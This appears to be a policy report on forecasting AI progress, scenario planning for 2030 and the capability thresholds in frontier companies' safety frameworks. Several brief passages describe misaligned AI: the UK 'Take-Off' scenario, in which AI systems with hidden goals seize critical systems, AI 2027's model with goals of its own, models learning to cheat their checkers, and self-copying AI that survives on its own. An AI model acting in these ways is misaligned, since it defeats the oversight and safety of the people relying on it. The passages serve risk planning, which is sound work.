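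| Organising | Children's party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film: close | Film of festival quality: not yet |
| Making games | Simple two-hour story game: probably done | Excellent ten-hour game: not yet |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 IMO: done | Paper fit for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and organising and video roughly on schedule. The number of tasks completed does not by itself support so strong a conclusion. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December (four from the first column and one from the second), or three by mid-August at a steady pace. The table shows between two and four completed, depending on how strictly one reads "probably" and "in spirit".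 She also points out that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

In her forecasts for 2025, she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

### The research intern

OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 is the most prominent AI milestone whose deadline has passed, but it is hard to score because the company set no pass mark and judged the outcome itself. According to Engadget, Altman had also called the intern and its 2028 successor the "core thrust of our research program", so the goal was a plan as much as a forecast.

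OpenAI used an AI agent to sort researchers' requests into successes and failures and to estimate how long each would have taken a person. It left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Those measurements ran only to July. In November, OpenAI reported that agents' success rate in October was 35% for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition of the intern includes tasks that take a few days, which are presumably harder. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

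None of this contradicts the announcement, because the definition requires only that the system *can* carry out such tasks under human direction. If "can" means "sometimes does", OpenAI met the goal on time. Someone who expects an intern to complete more than a third of day-long tasks might disagree. Both readings are reasonable, so the episode provides little evidence about how well OpenAI forecasts its own progress.

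The same problem will arise again in March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Whether OpenAI has met the goal will depend on how much less input counts as enough, and OpenAI could settle that now by publishing a threshold.

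### The acceleration that few expected

METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled surprised even people at METR. It was well above the factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for 2026. Anthropic had come closer about six weeks earlier, when it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document released with its Opus 5.5 model, according to thezvi.

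The size of Greenblatt's miss is uncertain, since METR's own margin of error reaches down to about 1.3, the top of his range.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) reported in April that he had nearly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%, though he called these guesses unstable. A forecaster can expect dramatic change within three years and still underestimate progress in the current year.

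Another of his April forecasts is due this month. He expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Redwood Research adds that he expected a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. The 50% forecast will be hard to settle because no one has a set of software tasks that take a person ten years.

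### AI models as forecasters

AI models now make forecasts themselves, and they are improving. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models and people on questions about the future. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got 0.101, where lower is better (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

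Metaculus has compared AI forecasters with people over several quarters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the AI systems beat the general public and come close to the community prediction but remain behind professional forecasters. Among the winning systems of autumn 2025, limiting how extreme a probability could get was the practice most strongly associated with success. This makes sense because the Brier score heavily penalizes a single confident mistake.

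Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, objects to some of the enthusiasm for AI forecasting. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that most of the resolved ones are short-term. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), also from Good Judgment, argues that people and AI will forecast best together.

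None of these tests is specifically about AI progress. The closest is probably *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which turned 4,760 real scientific advances from eight fields into questions for six models. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which approach would work, and when the result would appear.

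GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, worse than the 57% it would have scored by always answering no. Its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average, and the other five models also predicted dates that were too late. Extra information from before the event improved the forecasts but did not eliminate the errors.

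The forecasts may have been too late partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the questions. Every advance in the set had appeared by March 2026. Research that took longer than expected is missing, so even an unbiased forecaster's predictions would look too late on this test. The poor results on whether an advance would happen are harder to explain this way. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the best models, and newer ones may do better.

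People also use AI to grade forecasts. Cotra relied heavily on two models, Fable and Sol, to check her ten predictions. Fable's first answer was that AI had already produced a coherent four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. For the prediction about the children's party, Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer was different, and Cotra had to decide.

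### Near dates and distant ones

Forecasts about a year ahead have been most accurate when they extended a measured trend and gave a range. Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon is the best example. Panels did worse at predicting when a model would reach a particular score on a hard benchmark, and they usually expected it to happen later than it did.

The accuracy of a forecast depends on its subject as well as on how far ahead it looks. Most of the results that came earlier than forecast were in mathematics and programming, where a computer or a referee can check the answer and companies can train models on the same kind of problem. *AI 2027* predicted that the Chinese government and public opinion would move faster than they did, and nobody has yet left the planning of a wedding to an AI. A forecaster could reasonably move their dates earlier for tasks with checkable answers, and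 keep them the same or even move them later for anything that depends on institutions or on many people cooperating.

Past errors justify only a limited correction. The misses since 2021 are not independent, because they all come from one period in which spending grew unusually fast and a few new training methods appeared. Anyone who assumes that progress will always be faster than forecast will do badly if that growth ends. Some forecasters moved their AGI dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which shows how easy it is to overreact to a single year.

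Forecasts about more distant dates have almost no track record. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The tournament questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored looked at most three years ahead, and skill at those may not carry over to questions about 2050. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and its experts gave it 3%. Even those forecasts have four years left to run.

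## Scenario analysis and planning for several futures

Governments and companies have to plan for 2030 and beyond before they can find out whether long-range forecasts are accurate. Scenario analysis lets them start without agreeing on a forecast. Planners describe several different futures and check how each plan would turn out in all of them.

Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their actions would change that chance. A scenario includes causes as well as outcomes, so an official can look for the point at which a decision would have made a difference.

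### Building a set

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how officials built an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five topics that were both important and uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each topic they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and threw out the combinations that made no sense. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The officials wrote out those five in full.

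The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a similar method between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, dropping those that were mostly causes or effects of the others. The team then turned each factor into a yes-or-no question, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out the implausible and irrelevant sets, grouped the rest into ten outlines, and revised these with feedback from 20 outside experts.

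Most of the judgement goes into deciding which combinations to exclude. One of CFG's rules excluded any arms race between the United States and China unless AI had automated much of AI research, which removed a quarter of the 512 combinations. CFG reasoned that governments would not otherwise make AI a high enough priority for national security. But governments can also race towards a technology because they *expect* rapid gains from it, so the rule may have removed some futures that planners needed to consider.

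CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm. It considered these plausible but less relevant to policy. The share of scenarios that end badly is therefore not an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is.

Yes-or-no questions can also hide important changes. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Under CFG's definition, Anthropic's AI research would still not count as automated.

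Once the scenarios are written, a policy team asks of each one, in the Government Office for Science's words, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" The office left all UK government intervention out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed.

The last step is to name early signs that one scenario is becoming more likely than another. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and for AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any scenario in which advanced AI arrives late.

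### Three sets of futures

The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues is the most closely tied to measurements of capability. It rates AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The scores stay there until 2030 in the scenario where progress stalls. In the scenario where it accelerates, they rise to 5 on every ability except the two that involve the physical world, which reach 4.

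Each of the four classes also has a mechanism and a historical precedent. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did around 1960, when faster flight became impractical. It could slow, as antibiotic discovery did after researchers had found the drugs that were easiest to find. It could continue steadily, as it did under Moore's law, when computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. Or it could accelerate, as it did in DNA sequencing, where costs fell faster as new methods arrived.

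Hobbs and colleagues also project AI's time horizon in mid-2030, meaning the length of software task it could complete with a 50% success rate. They start from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In the stalling class, the horizon doubles once more and stops. In the slowing class, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating class, each takes 10% less time. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, and if each took 3% less, it would arrive in 2034.

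The UK set groups its scenarios by how capable AI becomes, then varies everything else:

| UK scenario | AI compared with people in 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, and defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | The same | Open-weight models nearly catch up, and misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People still oversee most work, and many new jobs appear |
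| Transformation Economy | The same | AI replaces many office workers, and the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six axes: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. The difference comes largely from who has the models and whether defenders keep up with attackers. A safety plan based only on a capability forecast would be the same for both scenarios.

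The 2023 set had five axes. For 2026 the office separated labour displacement from adoption, because AI can be widely used without replacing many workers. It also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability axis, renamed "safety" as "security" and rewrote every scenario. Only Augmented Growth, which the office added to balance risks with opportunities, has entirely new themes.

CFG had dropped job losses from its list because it saw them largely as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes. The UK set treats them as a separate uncertainty. Its two middle scenarios show why, since AI is about equally capable in both but far more people lose their jobs in Transformation Economy.

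CFG's *The future of AI* sorts its five scenarios by whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. In Plateau, a leading company tries one last gigantic training run in 2027. If the run disappoints, investors leave and society gets used to cheap, modest AI. If it succeeds, another company soon releases an open-weight model of similar ability, hackers remove the safeguards, and cyberattacks spread. The two endings require very different preparations, but nothing before 2027 shows which one will happen.

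The three sets of scenarios agree that both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration are possible, but they are not independent. Two of the OECD paper's authors gave CFG feedback on CFG's scenarios. The OECD interviewed a member of the UK's AI Security Institute, which also helped the Government Office for Science. The OECD and UK sets both use METR's time horizons. A mistake common in this small community could therefore appear in all three.

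### What the evidence of late 2026 rules out

The OECD's projections are specific enough to compare with later measurements. Its days have 24 hours, so its "24 days" for the continuing class means 576 hours of work, or about three and a half of METR's working months. The last column below starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November and assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months:

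| OECD class | What AI can do in 2030 | Software horizon in mid-2030 | When the current trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Short, clearly defined tasks with a lot of human help | 4 hours | Already passed |
| Slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | 48 hours | February 2027 |
| Continues | Many month-long digital projects under broad human direction | 576 hours | March 2028 |
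| Accelerates | Almost all professional work in digital environments | Over 730 hours | After April 2028 |

Progress did not stall in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. A slowdown that began in 2025 also looks very unlikely now, at least for software. Even if the doubling time went back to seven months, AI would reach a 48-hour horizon in about May 2027, three years early.

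The measured horizons have also exceeded the projections for the two faster classes. A year after the starting point, the continuing and accelerating projections are both about eight hours, less than a third of what METR measured. Changes to METR's task set probably account for some of the difference. But even if another change raised the measured horizon by 55%, as one did for GPT-5, removing that increase would still leave it at about twice the projected one.

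All this concerns software tasks with checkable answers, and the OECD's scenario classes cover much more. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks. The OECD includes variants of its main scenarios in which progress is uneven. In one variant of the stalling class, AI gets better at coding and mathematics but at little else. In a variant of the continuing class, it masters digital work but not physical work. In late 2026, progress in mathematics and programming looks like acceleration, but much less is known about everything else.

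Time horizons on real work are also growing rapidly, but from a lower level. By the estimate given earlier, the 50% horizon in OpenAI's own research rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is still below even the OECD's figure for a stall, but the growth is too fast for a stalled technology.

The timeline in CFG's Plateau scenario has matched events poorly. In it, AI progress has flattened by late 2026, funding has dried up, and analysts think an American recession is overwhelmingly likely. Instead, METR's time horizons kept growing quickly, and Anthropic had what MIT Technology Review called a blockbuster stock market debut. But the scenario's explanation for the slowdown could still be partly right. It says that AI improves wherever a computer can check the answer, but that every new field needs its own checker, and models learn to cheat it. This would explain why METR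 found strong results on checkable tasks and weak ones on tasks that need judgement.

The UK's slow scenarios have not been ruled out, mainly because their slowdown comes after 2028. Even their lowest capability score allows for systems substantially better than those of 2026. The OECD also notes that progress could continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop. Planners should therefore replace the scenario in which AI stalls at its 2025 level with one in which it stalls at a much higher level, which would require stronger defences.

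Early signs are most useful if they distinguish between similar scenarios. If METR's doubling time grew longer for three or four leading models in a row, a slowdown would become more likely. If AI-designed evaluations became good enough for METR's staff to use, that would suggest progress was spreading beyond checkable work. Planners would learn very little from a new record in competitive mathematics, because it fits every scenario except a stall.

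### One story with dates

Unlike these sets, *AI 2027* tells a single story until near the end of 2027. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI agents take over more of its research, China steals one of its models, and a later model turns out to have goals of its own. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether OpenBrain decides to slow down.

The dates give people something specific to disagree about. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi finds the story too slow, given how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is much too fast, based on the length of the research tasks that AI completes in real work. Both could be right if AI can greatly speed up research while still needing frequent help from people.

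The story's mechanisms are useful even if its dates are wrong. The theft comes before AI has automated most of OpenBrain's research, so a security team that plans to improve its defences after that automation can see that it would be too late. Stories like this also help people build larger sets of scenarios. CFG took early ideas about what to track, including competition between organisations, from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, and used *AI 2027*'s estimates of available computing power as an upper limit for its own.

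Each event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Planners who prepare only for that scenario are preparing for something that probably won't happen, even though each step seemed likely.

A year in a scenario's title also looks like a forecast. In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, three years earlier than co-author Lifland's own estimate. A scenario can reasonably use an early date that its authors take seriously, but readers can easily mistake it for their best estimate.

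### A safety policy in four futures

Suppose that a government requires AI companies to give an outside evaluator 60 days with every new frontier model before they release it. The evaluator tests for dangerous capabilities, and the company has to wait for the results. The OECD's assumptions show how much the best software horizon would grow during one such test in mid-2030:

| OECD class | Growth during the 60 days | Where the policy fails |
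|---|---|---|
| Stalls | None | Harm comes from models that people already have |
| Slows | About 7% | Few serious gaps |
| Continues | About 22% | Evaluators can't build hard enough tests in time |
| Accelerates | Nearly threefold | The company uses the model before releasing it |

If progress stalls, the policy soon achieves little, because new models are much like old ones that have already passed. Meanwhile, cheap copies spread and criminals get better at using them. A government would do more good by helping hospitals and small companies defend themselves.

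The policy works best in a slowdown. Models improve so little in 60 days that the results are still relevant when they arrive, and the evaluator can reuse most of the previous year's tests.

If progress continues, the evaluator needs tests based on work that takes people weeks or months. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building its Zero Energy range, so an evaluator who starts when the model arrives will not finish in time. The evaluator has to start about a year earlier, based on a forecast.

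The policy fails if progress accelerates. During the 60 days, the company can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. When the evaluator reports, the company may already have a system with almost three times the time horizon, and the report will be about the old one. A spy could also steal the model at any time, since the law restricts only its release.

The government could fix several of these faults by starting the 60 days when the company first wants to use the model internally, paying for tests in advance, and requiring the evaluator to retest older models as people find new uses for them. Building tests early is relatively cheap and helps in every class except a stall.

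The delay to internal use is harder to justify. In the accelerating class it would protect people, but in the slowing class it would hold up useful research for little benefit. And if progress were accelerating, a company that waited while its competitors carried on could fall more than one doubling behind with each model. The rule would therefore have to cover all the leading companies, probably in more than one country. Even with a better-designed test, the government would have to decide how seriously to take the accelerating class.

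### Whether to attach probabilities

None of the three institutions assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The OECD considers the evidence too uncertain to do so, and the Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. CFG considered adding them but decided to focus readers' attention on the decisions that lead to each future.

Sarma and colleagues argue that planning doesn't require precise probabilities. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 even if they think it unlikely, and without first agreeing on a probability. They argue that AI planners should likewise choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for.

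Experience since the OECD's interviews supports this advice. The nine experts it consulted expected performance by 2030 that matched the scenario classes in which progress slows or continues. A government that had prepared only for those two classes would have been surprised by how fast AI improved at software in 2026.

But a government can't prepare for every plausible disaster, and the three tests do not show how much to spend on each. Calling a scenario plausible is also a vague judgement about its probability. When CFG discards a combination as implausible, it in effect treats the probability as too low to matter. Readers who are given no probabilities may also assume bad ones, such as a 25% chance for each of the OECD's four classes.

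Planners often need only a break-even probability to decide whether to fund a measure. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L in one scenario and do nothing in the others, it pays for itself when the chance of that scenario is above C/L. Suppose that stronger security at AI companies costs $200 million and would prevent $20 billion of damage if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 1%. Officials who put that chance at 10% and 60% can agree on the purchase without resolving their disagreement about the forecast.

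This works badly when the costs and benefits are closer. If delaying internal use would cost $5 billion and prevent the same $20 billion of damage, the break-even chance is 25%, and the two officials would disagree. They would then need a real forecast, preferably a conditional one. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to estimate how the future would change under different policies and to combine these estimates with scenarios.

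### Persuasive stories and comfortable ones

Scenario writers make their work vivid so that people will take it seriously, but vividness can distort judgement. In a 1983 study, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, and gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

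CFG advises readers to compare trends across its scenarios and not to rely on single numbers. Reading several scenarios should reduce the influence of any one of them, but it may not reduce it enough. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported experiments in which experts imagined many possible futures in detail. The probabilities they then gave added up to more than 100%, because each future had come to seem more likely. Planners who need probabilities should therefore collect them before a scenario workshop.

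A set of scenarios can also make planners too comfortable. Sarma and colleagues warn against building plans around futures that are pleasant and seem probable. With three scenarios, people tend to choose the middle one. The OECD used four classes, but its experts' expectations still fell in the middle two. In the UK set, planners are probably most tempted to choose Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms and people keep control.

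Sarma and colleagues reply that preparing for a hard scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true of the tests built in advance but not of the delay to internal use, so planners have to check whether each measure would also work in easier scenarios.

### Stories that change what happens

A published scenario can influence the events it describes. If companies improve their security after reading a story about stolen models, they may prevent the theft. A story about an arms race could help start one, because a government that expects its rival to race has a reason to start first. Sarma and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

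These stories reach powerful people. US Vice-President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. The OECD's scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a note on the paper by Hobbs and colleagues. OpenAI seems to see a related risk in its own publications. In its November account of how AI is speeding up its research, it asks readers not to take the figures to mean that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

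People have read *AI 2027*, but it would be hard to show that any government acted differently because of it. Not publishing scenarios wouldn't remove the problem, since AI companies make and announce plans based on their own expectations. Scenario writers can at least avoid presenting a race as inevitable. CFG does this by presenting its Diplomacy scenario alongside Arms Race. The two follow similar paths until 2027, when a major AI incident leads to tighter control in Diplomacy and a state-backed training run pushes progress forward in Arms Race.

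There is little evidence that AI scenarios lead to better decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across the UK government have used its 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. That shows demand, but officials might find a workshop useful and still write the same policy afterwards. Sarma and colleagues cite general experience rather than a measured effect. A literature review by Neels, cited by CFG, found that foresight for technology governance still has no standard framework, so it is hard to compare exercises. Tetlock's experiments found that scenarios made people's probability estimates worse, but they did not measure the quality of people's plans.

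The Government Office for Science could test this with its own scenarios. It could randomly assign half of 40 policy teams already drafting AI plans to a scenario workshop, and the other half to an ordinary briefing of the same length. A year later, reviewers who didn't know which teams had attended the workshop could judge how well each plan had worked, given what AI had actually done.

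## Capability thresholds that trigger action

A company that plans for several futures still needs a rule for when to act. Most leading AI companies use capability thresholds for this. People who disagree about when an ability will arrive can agree on what to do when it does. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such "if-then commitments", expected far wider support for a pause under stated conditions than for an immediate one, according to a passage quoted in the forum debate on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

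### From a harm to a rule

To set a threshold, a company starts with a harm and works out which AI ability would make it much more likely. For a biological attack that kills very large numbers of people, that ability is supplying expertise, because most people who might want to carry out such an attack lack it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

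Next the company needs a test. It can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so it uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks with and without AI. These can overstate the risk, because a model may answer textbook questions well but be poor at working out why an experiment failed. They can also understate it, because a volunteer may give up sooner than a terrorist would.

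Someone then has to decide how much help from a model counts as "significant." Suppose 10% of novices complete a harmless task using only the internet and 30% complete it with the model's help. The company should decide before the trial whether that increase is enough, because afterwards it will know which answer would delay its product.

When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic promises to use classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model. It first applied these measures to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

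Even a trigger that works doesn't guarantee protection. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

The same harm can need more than one threshold. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could do the work of a world-leading weapons specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. At this higher threshold, the likely attacker is a well-funded team, so Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards and security that such a team could not reliably defeat.

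### Three companies' thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". These are the main thresholds in the two frameworks and in Anthropic's July 2026 policy:

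| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Helps people with basic training make weapons; at a higher level, replaces a top specialist | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones | Helps attackers with modest resources cause severe harm |
| Cyber | None | High: removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacks many hardened systems without human help | Helps enough with major attacks to cause severe harm |
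| AI research | Replaces all the company's researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Speeds up progress substantially, or can replace any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

The companies have fairly similar thresholds for biology but not for AI research. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic would be right at Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's, which is fivefold. What it means for a company to have "crossed its threshold" therefore depends on the company.

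The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework likewise allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

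This worry about competition is reasonable, but it makes the threshold a weaker promise. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Leading companies are often only months apart, so that condition will rarely hold.

### A duty to forecast

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) combines capability thresholds with forecasting. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what models can do. They then estimate when they will develop a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached.

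The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on outside forecasts and surveys, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company could estimate a 30% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within six months and a 70% chance within eighteen. The regulator could later check many such estimates against what happened, but the public may not be able to, since companies don't have to publish their frameworks in full.

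### Thresholds in training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26.

A company can calculate before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The choice of prompt or scaffold doesn't affect this total.

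But training compute is a weak proxy for ability. It excludes the inference compute that users add later. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that much of the improvement in 2025 came without larger training runs. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given performance at the 2012 to 2023 rate, they will cut it about 22-fold in three years. A model equal to one trained with 10^25 operations would then need only 4.5 × 10^23, far below the threshold.

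Compute works better as a filter for deciding which developers have to test their models. The test results then determine which protections a model needs. Under SB 53, large developers above a compute threshold have to publish a safety framework that includes their own capability thresholds. A regulator can change the compute threshold every year or two without redesigning the tests.

### How far below the danger to set the trigger

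A company that waits until a model is dangerous before it starts building protection will be late. How early it has to start depends on how fast the ability grows, how often the company tests, and how long its response takes. In the worst case, a model crosses the trigger just after a test. The company then learns of it only at the next test and needs further time to respond. Over that period the ability grows by a factor of

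M = 2^((I + R)/T)

where I is the interval between tests, R is the response time and T is the doubling time. The trigger therefore belongs at 1/M of the dangerous level.

METR's current doubling time for software tasks is 3.6 months. With tests every six months and a six-month response, M is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10. If experts judge that a system becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 200 hours on some kind of attack, the company should start its response at 20 hours. Small changes to the schedule make a large difference:

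| Doubling time | Tests every | Response takes | Growth before protection | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10-fold | 1/10 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3.3-fold | about 1/3 |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 6 months | 32-fold | 1/32 |
| 3.6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 3.8-fold | about 1/4 |
| 3.6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1.5-fold | about 2/3 |

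The third row supports Sarma and colleagues' warning that annual assessments will be too slow if major capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

Measurement error requires a wider margin. With METR's usual twofold error, the measured figure might be half the true one, so the trigger has to move from a tenth of the dangerous level to a twentieth. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's interval was 5.5 times the central estimate, which would put the trigger at about 1/55. The ability may also grow faster than the company thinks. If it doubles every three months, it grows 16-fold in a year, so the trigger should be at 1/16 of the dangerous level even before allowing for error.

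A wide margin makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a company sets its trigger at a twentieth, its measurement is accurate, and a test falls on the day the model crosses it. The protection is then ready almost ten months before anyone needs it. If the measurement was twice the true figure, the protection is ready about 13 months early. If progress stalls, nobody ever needs the protection.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the measure it triggers. Ten months of unnecessary screening for dangerous requests is a nuisance, but delaying for ten months a model that would earn $500 million a month loses about $5 billion, and people who would have used it for defence or medicine have to go without it. After a few false alarms, managers will also be less inclined to believe the next one.

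A company can reduce this cost by acting in stages. It could start building the protection and begin monthly tests at a twentieth of the dangerous level. Once it can switch the protection on within a month, it can put off the expensive step, such as delaying a release, until about a third of the dangerous level and still allow for a twofold measurement error. If the measurement is accurate, the company takes that step less than five months too early.

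In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for AI systems that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would not automatically trigger stronger protections. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier, less demanding thresholds for AI research may also be sensible, but does not set any.

The same October 2024 revision dropped a numerical safety margin, a planned sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models Anthropic tested and the dangerous level. That buffer equals about nine months of progress at the growth rate given earlier, about 11-fold a year. Anthropic (2026) explains that it couldn't make confident predictions about such a buffer with its techniques. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a buffer.

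Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were worse at revealing what models could do. At today's doubling time, the extra three months allow another 1.8-fold growth, so the longer interval is safer only if the slower tests reduce underestimates by more than that. Anthropic has since shortened part of the process. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

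The EU code also requires companies to leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for improvements after testing, but it does not specify how large the margin should be. The formula is one way to choose the size, as long as the quantity that doubles is related to the danger. A time horizon measured on tidy software tasks may not be related to it.

### Two years of progress in one

The clearest test of a capability threshold so far is that of Anthropic's threshold for AI research. The threshold exists because fast progress could bring all the other dangerous abilities before anyone is ready. OpenAI warned in its first framework, from 2023, that such rapid gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

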